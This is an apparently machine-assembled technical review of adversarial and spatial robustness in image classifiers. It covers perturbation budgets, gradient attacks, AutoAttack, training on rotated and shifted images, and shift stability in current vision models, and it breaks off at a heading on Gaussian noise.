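# Data augmentation and preprocessing as defences for image classifiers

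## How image classifiers fail and how defences are tested

Data augmentation and input preprocessing are two simple ways to make an image classifier more reliable on pictures that differ from its training photographs. In augmentation, the developer adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or noisy ones, and keeps their labels. Preprocessing applies an operation such as JPEG compression to every picture before the classifier receives it. Both can help with poor cameras and bad weather. Researchers have also proposed both as defences against people who alter images on purpose to cause errors, but they have worked much less well for this purpose. How well a defence appears to work can also vary greatly with the test used.

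### What a classifier computes

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

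Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over training images x with correct labels y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This procedure doesn't account for images unlike those in the training set. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, doesn't measure performance on such images, because the test images normally come from the same source as the training images. The other two datasets that matter here are MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

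### Three kinds of failure

Rotating or shifting an image is enough to make a good classifier fail. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tried 775 combinations per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Even without a search for the worst combination, small random rotations and shifts reduced some classifiers' accuracy by up to 30%.

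Common corruptions are image degradations that arise without an attacker, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog or compression artefacts. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet photographs. For each type, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline. The average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7 against AlexNet's 100. Part of this gap reflects ResNet-50's lower error on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

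An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by altering each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST they allowed a much larger change, 0.25, which still left the digits readable to people. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

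Such attacks predate the current generation of networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite cases from 2004 in which researchers evaded linear spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently used gradients to search for misleading inputs. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" and noticed that an image computed to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture or training set. Their search method was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues contributed a formula that computes a misleading image in one step.

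Making a classifier resistant to one kind of failure does not make it resistant to others. Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotation were largely unrelated, and that combining the two attacks reduced accuracy more than either did alone.

### The perturbation budget

A test has to cap how much an attacker can change a picture, because an attacker with no limit could replace it with a different one. The symbol δ denotes the list of changes to the pixel values, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the cap on the size of δ. Two ways of measuring that size are common.

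- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255, common on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. The attacker may spread it thinly or concentrate it.

Perturbation budgets in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are not directly comparable. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image allows one value to change by half the brightness range, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.009 each. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, over three times that ℓ2 budget.

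Neither norm matches human judgement very well. A slight rotation moves every edge and so counts as a large change, though a person sees the same object. An adversarial patch, which alters one small region without limit, also exceeds any modest ℓ∞ budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that such budgets correspond poorly to real threats, but defend them because a model that fails under a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. They also ask attackers to stay within the stated budget, because breaking an ℓ2 defence with an ℓ∞ perturbation is interesting but does not refute its robustness claim.

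### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average probability that a classifier answers correctly on corrupted images, with each corruption weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness measures the worst case, so an image passes only if the classifier gets it right for every perturbation δ within the budget.

A toy classifier shows how far apart these can be. Suppose it multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Let the ℓ∞ budget be 8/255, about 0.031, and ignore the limits at 0 and 1. An attacker who knows the weights and wants a higher total raises every value that has weight +1 and lowers every value that has weight −1. All 3,072 changes then push the same way, and the total shifts by

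3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.

Now let coin tosses decide which values go up and which go down. The change to each pixel value is exactly as large as before, but the effects mostly cancel. The shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7.

The crafted shift is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. This factor grows with image size and is about 388 for 224 × 224 colour images, a common input size for ImageNet networks.

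If a cat picture has a total of 10, noise with random signs at full strength would have to shift the total by nearly six standard deviations to flip the answer, which happens in fewer than one draw in 200 million. A tester who tried a million noisy copies would almost certainly see no error. The attacker can bring the total to zero by changing each pixel value by only 10/3,072, which is less than one brightness step.

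This example puts numbers to an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues. They show that for weights of average size m over n dimensions, the crafted shift is εmn, while zero-mean noise has no effect on average. When they trained a real network with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, it misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial digits, hardly better than the 89.4% without noise. Training on adversarial digits reduced the error to 17.9%.

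They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but later evidence gives this claim less support. These networks consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along different directions and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. The adversarial direction also crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The toy example therefore reliably shows why random testing misses crafted errors, but it is a poor guide to what happens inside a deep network.

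### Who chooses the input

Many tests, such as ImageNet-C and random rotations, involve no attacker. A good score on them supports claims about robustness to camera and weather effects, but not about security against attackers.

An oblivious attacker computes the perturbation against the undefended classifier, unaware that a defence exists. This test is too easy to pass. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a network that kept 86.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations computed on a conventionally trained version of the same network, but 45.8% against perturbations computed on its own gradients. Carlini and colleagues describe withstanding an oblivious attacker as "an absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying that threat by itself.

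A query-only attacker cannot see inside the system but can submit images and read the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the winning label. This is a realistic position for anyone attacking a commercial service. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The grid search over rotations is a query-only attack because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

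A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack against the whole pipeline, including preprocessing. Carlini and colleagues hold that defences should be tested against attackers who are both, following the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure when everything about it is public except a small, replaceable secret. That secret can include random numbers the defence draws afresh for each image, but not the design of the filter.

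Defences should be tested with adaptive attacks because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but the model still misclassifies the same inputs. Standard attacks then fail, and measured accuracy is high until someone recovers the gradient by querying the model or choosing a different loss.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel value: the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, uses only the signs:

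x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Applied to the toy classifier, FGSM produces exactly the crafted perturbation described above, and no other perturbation within the budget does better. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and corrects its course at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))].

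Here Π projects the image back into the budget. For ℓ∞, it clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness steps and moves of 2 steps each, with 7 moves per image during training and 20 in their hardest test.

Madry and colleagues tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) finds something close to the worst case. Starting from 100,000 random points around the same image, it kept finding different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that, for pixel changes, no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. For rotations and shifts, however, Engstrom and colleagues found a loss surface so uneven that gradient attacks got stuck, and trying every combination on a grid worked far better.

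Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are, while adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Each round of adversarial training has two stages. PGD perturbs a batch of training images against the current model, and the model then updates its parameters on the perturbed batch with the correct labels. *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Smith, 2019) describes this as a form of data augmentation, though unlike a rotated copy, a perturbed copy depends on the model and changes as the model changes. Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large perturbation budget, the network learned to handle one-step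 perturbations but had no robustness against PGD.

### AutoAttack

A badly tuned PGD attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. PGD can also fail because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but pushes that confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence with gradients of almost exactly zero. PGD had little effect on it until they divided the logits by a constant.

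AutoAttack tests defences with a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four.

- Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε and halve them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits, which rescaling cannot affect.
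- FAB, also a white-box attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes in square blocks and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their bundle of attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and it dropped by more than 10% for 13 models. They still offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, because robust accuracy is only an upper bound, based on the share of images that the attacks tried so far have failed to break.

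Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, so a preprocessing filter that blocks gradients leaves only Square Attack working. An adaptive tester gets round this by replacing the filter with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (BPDA) or, if the filter is random, by averaging gradients over many draws (EOT).

### How researchers class defences

Recent work divides defences into empirical and certified ones. The evidence for an empirical defence comes from attacking it, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains. A certified defence supplies a proof for an individual image that the answer stays correct for every δ within the budget, and certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) classes both preprocessing and adversarial training as empirical. However, some schemes that classify many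 noisy or partly masked copies of an image do come with proofs.

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, sort image-classification defences mostly by whether they act on the model, in re-training or on the input, with a separate group for patches. The grouping is useful, but the survey's performance figures need to be read with caution. For example, it repeats the original result for defensive distillation, a training method that cut one attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Vassilev and colleagues note that a later attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, was effective against this method.

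That sequence is typical. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists defences that adaptive attackers evaded: ten detection methods; seven defences that relied on masked gradients, out of nine from a single 2018 conference; and thirteen more from 2018 to 2020. Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, certified techniques and formal verification the most promising directions, and do not list fixed input filters or ordinary augmentation. Adversarial training, however, lowers accuracy on clean images, and its protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Randomized smoothing, a certified technique that classifies many noisy copies of each image, gives proofs that typically cover only changes too small for the eye to detect.

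## Training on rotated and shifted images

The obvious remedy for a classifier that fails on rotated or shifted images is to train it on such images. Engstrom and colleagues tried this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a good deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it improved average accuracy but barely changed worst-case accuracy.

### The transformation and three ways to attack

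Take the centre of the image as the point (0, 0). Rotating the image by an angle θ and then shifting it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The new positions usually fall between pixels, so the software blends neighbouring values (bilinear interpolation). Areas left empty at the edges become black. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or 24 pixels on ImageNet images 299 pixels wide. A 30° rotation moves a point 15 pixels from the centre by almost 8 pixels.

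An attacker has only three numbers to choose: θ, δu and δv. The experiments compared three ways of choosing them.

- The gradient attacker knows the network's weights. It starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, adjusting the three numbers instead of the pixel values.
- The worst-of-10 attacker tries ten random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss. It needs only the network's outputs.
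- The grid attacker tries all 775 settings, which combine 31 angles with five shifts in each direction.

A finer grid would not have changed the results much. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml repeated some tests with 7,500 settings and found only slightly lower accuracy (*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, 2019).

The gradient attacker had the most information but did worst. It left the standard CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while ten random guesses reduced accuracy to 20.1% and the grid reduced it to 2.8%. A single random rotation and shift left 60.9%, so 200 gradient steps did no better than one random guess. The two were also nearly equal on ImageNet, at 63.1% for the gradient attacker and 63.4% for one random setting.

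Engstrom and colleagues attribute the weakness of gradient attacks that use rotations and shifts to the uneven loss surface, which has many low local maxima. The attack stops at the nearest one. On MNIST, the surface had fewer maxima but large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. Attacks that change pixels seldom get stuck this way, and the researchers suspect that low maxima are harder to escape when an attack has only a few parameters to vary.

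Testing a defence only with a gradient attacker can make it look fully robust when it isn't. The ImageNet network trained on rotated images kept 66.1% accuracy against the gradient attacker, about the same as on unaltered images, but the grid attacker cut its accuracy to 32.9%.

### What random augmentation achieves

For ordinary augmentation, Engstrom and colleagues gave every training image a new random rotation and shift at each step. They drew these either from the attacker's range or from a wider one that allowed rotations up to 40° and shifts up to about 13% of the image width. The table gives their results in percent. "Random" is accuracy under one random setting per image, and "grid" is accuracy when the attacker may pick any of the 775 settings.

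| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 random | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet clean | ImageNet random | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Standard without random crops | 90.3 | 54.6 | 1.9 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 16.5 |
| Random settings, ±30° | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Random settings, ±40° | 88.8 | 91.2 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 33.9 |
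| Worst of 10, ±30° | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst of 10, ±40° | 91.0 | 92.1 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 50.2 |

On MNIST, augmentation raised grid accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, it raised grid accuracy by 56 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy by 1.5 points and accuracy under random settings by 5, but lowered clean accuracy by 10.

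Average accuracy can rise without the worst case improving because the grid score counts an image as wrong if the network misclassifies it at any of the 775 settings. A single such error hardly affects the random score, which averages over settings.

With standard training, the network classified 31.4% of ImageNet images correctly at every setting. Its accuracy at random settings was 63.4%, so it must have been right at about 47% of settings, on average, for the remaining images. The same rough calculation gives 53% after augmentation. The network got more settings right on vulnerable images, but very few of those images became safe at every setting.

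Random augmentation puts little pressure on the network to improve further, because it minimises the average loss over random settings and an angle that rarely causes errors adds little to that average. The bad angles also don't form a single range that training could cover. Engstrom and colleagues marked the angles that fooled the network on 50 images and found scattered stretches. Most images had only a few bad settings, but a sizeable minority failed at a fifth or more of the settings in the grid.

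Figures in the same table may explain the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet. Standard training already includes random crops, a form of augmentation that accounts for nearly half of the standard network's grid accuracy (31.4% with crops and 16.5% without). When the attacker could only shift the image, the standard network scored 60.4%, the network without crops 45.2% and the one trained on random rotations and shifts 45.7%. The last two figures are close, so the rotations and shifts may have replaced the benefit of the crops instead of adding to it. The authors don't discuss this.

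The augmented ImageNet network was also more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.6%) than on unaltered ones (66.0%). Its training images would almost never have included an upright, centred picture without black edges, so unaltered photographs were slightly unusual inputs.

### Black borders and mirrored borders

Standard networks misclassify rotated and shifted images even when no part of the image is cut off. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas before transforming it, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. The standard networks' grid accuracy was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet figure was half the accuracy measured without the canvas. Cropping, which removes the corners of an image rotated inside a fixed frame, is therefore not the main cause of the errors.

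Augmentation helped more in this setting, raising ImageNet grid accuracy from 15.4% to 28.5%, but it again lowered accuracy on clean images by about 9 percentage points. The near-zero gain in the main experiment thus depends partly on how strong the standard network was.

Another experiment on CIFAR-10 filled the empty edges with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. A network trained with black edges had 59.9% grid accuracy on the attacker's images with black edges, but 40.6% on those with mirrored edges. A network trained with mirrored edges scored 54.0% on mirrored edges and 41.5% on black ones. Training on a random mixture gave 57.0% on black edges and 52.6% on mirrored ones. The angles and shifts were the same throughout, so part of what the networks had learned was specific to how the border looked.

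### Training on the worst of ten copies, and voting

Adversarial training would train the network on the worst rotation and shift of each image, but searching the full grid for every image would multiply the training time by hundreds, and gradients don't find the worst case reliably. Engstrom and colleagues used the worst-of-10 attacker instead. At each step they applied ten random combinations of rotation and shift to an image, ran the network on all ten copies and updated it on the copy with the highest loss. This needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, and takes about six times as long as standard training.

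The gain was largest where random augmentation had failed. ImageNet grid accuracy rose to 52.8% with no loss of clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 grid accuracy reached 69.2%, or 71.2% when training covered the wider range. Ten samples from a continuous range make a weak attack, but training on the hardest of the ten puts more weight on the rotations and shifts that count for little in an average.

The second method works after training. For each input, the system makes several random copies, rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image width, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. An attacker who has found one bad angle no longer controls the angle that the network sees. The price is one run of the network per copy. (Other defences rotate inputs at test time to disrupt pixel perturbations, which is a different use of the same operation.)

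Voting did little for networks trained without rotations. It raised the standard CIFAR-10 network's grid accuracy from 2.8% to 7.9% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%, because it turned harmless inputs into unfamiliar ones. On MNIST, it lowered even the standard network's grid accuracy, from 26.0% to 18.8%. Voting was more useful for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained on random rotations and shifts, where it raised both clean and grid accuracy. It raised the augmented ImageNet network's accuracy from 32.9% to 44.5% on the grid and from 66.0% to 72.4% on clean images, recovering much of the accuracy lost through augmentation. For the ImageNet networks with worst-of-10 training, voting raised grid accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by about a point.

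Worst-of-10 training and voting together gave the best results, with grid accuracies of 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network was trained on rotations up to 40°. This makes sense, because an attacker's 30° rotation and the voter's 15° rotation can add up to 45°. The best ImageNet system was still 18 percentage points less accurate in the worst setting than on clean images.

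### Penalties for inconsistency, and networks with built-in symmetry

Worst-of-10 training tells the network the correct label for a rotated copy, but it doesn't directly require the same output for the copy and the original. Yang and colleagues added this requirement as a penalty. For an image x with label y and a transformed copy x′, their method minimises

L(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)),

where f(x) is the network's output, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is zero when the network assigns the same probabilities to both versions and grows as they differ.

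On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy was 58.3% with random augmentation, 71.2% with worst-of-10 training and 77.5% with worst-of-10 training plus the penalty. Applying the penalty to one random copy per image needs less computation and reached 73.5%, still above worst-of-10 training without the penalty. The highest figure, 78.9%, came from a variant that found its training copies with five gradient steps. Gradients can therefore supply useful training examples, even though they are a poor way to test for bad rotations. The comparison slightly favours the penalised networks because λ was chosen by grid accuracy on the test images, but the gain held over a wide range of λ.

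Another approach is to build the symmetry into the network. In a rotation-equivariant network, rotating the input rearranges the internal features in a predictable way, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. Yang and colleagues tested one designed for quarter turns, shifts and mirror images. Trained without rotated images, it had 16.9% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.5% for their ordinary network. Adding rotated images raised these figures to 71.6% and 58.3%, but the equivariant network still scored below the networks trained with worst-of-10 and the penalty. It needs the augmentation because a design based on 90° turns guarantees nothing for a turn of 10°.

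Other comparisons are consistent with this. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found equivariant networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues, 2023) found no significant advantage for special architectures over plain augmentation when training images were rotated through the full circle. However, it measured only average accuracy, on which plain augmentation already does well.

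Yang and colleagues also proved that robustness to rotation need not reduce clean accuracy if training data is unlimited and rotating an image never changes the probability of each label. Under these conditions, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. In agreement with the theorem, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that already vary in tilt. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 90.4%. Real training sets do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they are finite and most photographs in them are upright.

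### Whether the invariance carries over to new images

Training a network on each image at many positions may teach it to ignore position only in those images and others like them, rather than in all images. Azulay and Weiss (2018) found strong evidence for this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

In one study, researchers moved test images by a single pixel and counted how often networks trained on ImageNet with random crops changed their predicted class. They applied one fixed shift to each image rather than searching for a shift that would change the prediction. When they cropped the images as in training, the predicted class changed for about 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. When they shrank each image and placed it on a black background, the rate approached 30% for some networks.

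Subsampling causes these failures, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. A subsampling layer discards some values, for example by keeping only every second one. Suppose a filter responds only when an ear is exactly at its centre. If the next layer keeps only even positions, the response disappears when the ear moves from an even pixel to an odd one. In InceptionResNetV2, the combined subsampling factor is 60, so the network is exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts and would have to learn invariance to the others through training.

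To see what the networks had learned from training, Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though all the images in this test were cropped the same way as the training images.

They attribute this pattern to how photographers frame their subjects. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, show the dog's face close up and in the centre. A network can fit these pictures perfectly by ignoring small movements of large, centred faces, and the training loss doesn't require it to treat a small dog in a corner the same way.

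Wider augmentation made networks stable on more kinds of images, but their stability was still limited. When one CIFAR-10 network was trained on shrunken, shifted images with black backgrounds and another on enlarged, cropped ones, each became stable mainly on the kind of image it had seen in training. The experiment with black and mirrored borders also suggests that stability depends on the training images.

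Blurring the features before each subsampling step, as is recommended in signal processing, also helped only partly. A one-pixel shift still changed the prediction for about 15% of small embedded images. A network with no subsampling at all was perfectly invariant to shifts and reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it needs too much computation for large images.

Predictions remain somewhat unstable even under the transformations used in training. In *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations*, Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu (2022) trained networks on images rotated by up to 15°, then rotated test images through the same range in steps of 1°. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a ResNet-18's prediction changed at 15.7% of the steps on average. Also rotating and shifting the network's internal feature maps during training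 reduced this only to 14.4%.

### Robustness to rotation and to pixel changes

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the grid attack on networks trained against ℓ∞ pixel perturbations. On CIFAR-10, such a network had 6.0% accuracy under the attack, compared with 2.8% for the standard network. On MNIST, it had 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. Training against pixel perturbations therefore gave no useful protection from the grid attack, and on MNIST it made the network much more vulnerable.

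In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) argue that improving one of the two kinds of robustness reduces the other. When they trained networks on progressively larger rotations, resistance to pixel attacks steadily declined. Training against progressively larger pixel perturbations reduced consistency under rotation. Their rotations were random, up to 180° either way, so these are average-case results. The table shows their accuracy percentages for one network design on CIFAR-10.

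| Training | Clean | Pixel attack (PGD, 8/255) | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks only | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Rotations only | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Pixel attacks first, then rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Pixel attacks on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotations first, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Training for one kind of robustness and then the other failed because the second stage erased the robustness gained in the first. Training on both together partly worked, but clean accuracy was 25 points lower than with training on pixel attacks alone. The curriculum in the last row, which increases the rotation range and the pixel budget in stages, did better than simple joint training in all three columns but stayed well below the best results from single-purpose training.

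Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial dataset. One feature agrees with the label with probability p and is too large for an attacker to reverse. Many weak features together predict the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can make them indicate the wrong label by changing each one slightly. A classifier that relies on the weak features is therefore more accurate but easier to attack than one that relies on the strong feature. If p is 0.7, a classifier with 99% accuracy on transformed inputs can have at most about 58% accuracy under attack. The proof adapts an earlier result about clean accuracy, so it describes a general tension between accuracy and pixel robustness more than anything specific to rotation.

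Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) give a more specific reason in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. A linear classifier that must ignore circular shifts, where pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other, can separate two classes only by their average brightness. This discards nearly all the information in the image and leaves a small gap between the classes, which an attacker can easily cross.

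The conflict looks milder for smaller transformations. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks against a strong white-box pixel attack and a grid of 300 settings of limited rotation and shift. Training against pixel changes alone gave 53.0% accuracy under the pixel attack and 18.5% under the grid. Training against rotations and shifts alone gave 0% and 82.0%. A network trained on a random mix of pixel attacks, spatial attacks and combinations of the two reached 49.5% and 76.0%, and its clean accuracy was only about one percentage point below the pixel-trained network's. One network can therefore keep most of both kinds of robustness, at least for limited rotations.

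An attacker can also combine the two, first choosing the worst rotation and shift and then adding a pixel perturbation. This reduced the jointly trained network's accuracy to 35.3% and the pixel-trained one's to 3.5%. Published robust accuracy for pixel perturbations is usually measured on upright, centred images, so it can overstate accuracy against an attacker who can also rotate the image.

### Current vision models

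Later models train on far more images, and the added variety might have solved the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with realistic shifts, where one column of pixels leaves the frame and a new one enters, as when a camera turns slightly. They counted how many images had their predicted class change under the worst available shift.

One-pixel shifts changed the predicted class of 6.5% of images for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection, and nine-pixel shifts changed it for 15.8%. The corresponding rates were 13.5% and 30.2% for the older ResNet-50. They were 14.6% and 34.8% for OpenCLIP, which was trained on images with captions, so scale alone did not guarantee an improvement. DINOv2's internal features were less stable than its predicted labels. When Shifman and Weiss used these features to find the most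 similar picture among others of the same class, a one-pixel shift could change the result for 38% of images.

Their remedy is a preprocessing step that needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the image moves by a pixel, the same crop is usually still present and still scores highest, so the network receives identical pixels. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even a filter of random numbers works. With this step, DINOv2's predicted class changed for 1.2% of images under one-pixel shifts, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The step protects less against larger shifts because the highest-scoring crop more often leaves the frame, and at nine pixels the predicted class still changed for 10.6% of images.

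Vision transformers also differ from one another in how well they handle shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compared several of them under two kinds of realistic shift. The plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than Swin and CvT when the crop moved, but did better than both when the image moved by a fraction of a pixel. Large rotations remain difficult for DINOv2's features. *What DINO saw* (2026) used these features to label the regions of a picture and scored their overlap with the correct regions. The score fell from 0.76 for upright images to 0.46 for images rotated by 90°, even after the features had been rotated back.

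Recent tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, mostly measure related skills. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On photographs turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10° to 90°, GPT-5.2 scored 75.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9%. Four open models scored between 50.3% and 77.7% on photographs, and all their errors there were failures to recognise true rotations.

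Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise familiar objects in both pictures instead of comparing shapes. Azulay and Weiss found something similar in much older networks, where stability also depended on familiarity. However, a model can still name a tilted object correctly even if it fails this matching task or the test in *RotBench* (2025), in which GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably tell a 90° rotation from a 270° one.

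Evidence on rotation training for vision-language models is limited and mixed. Fine-tuning in *RotBench* made models much better at identifying upside-down images but no better at telling 90° from 270°. A thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), reports that Gemma-3's image descriptions became unstable under rotation and that fine-tuning on rotated images fully corrected this. Its evaluation of the descriptions used four qualitative labels and a fixed set of rotations. None of these tests searches for the worst case among small rotations and shifts, the setting in which random augmentation fell short on ImageNet.

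## Training with Gaussian noise, over whole images and in patches

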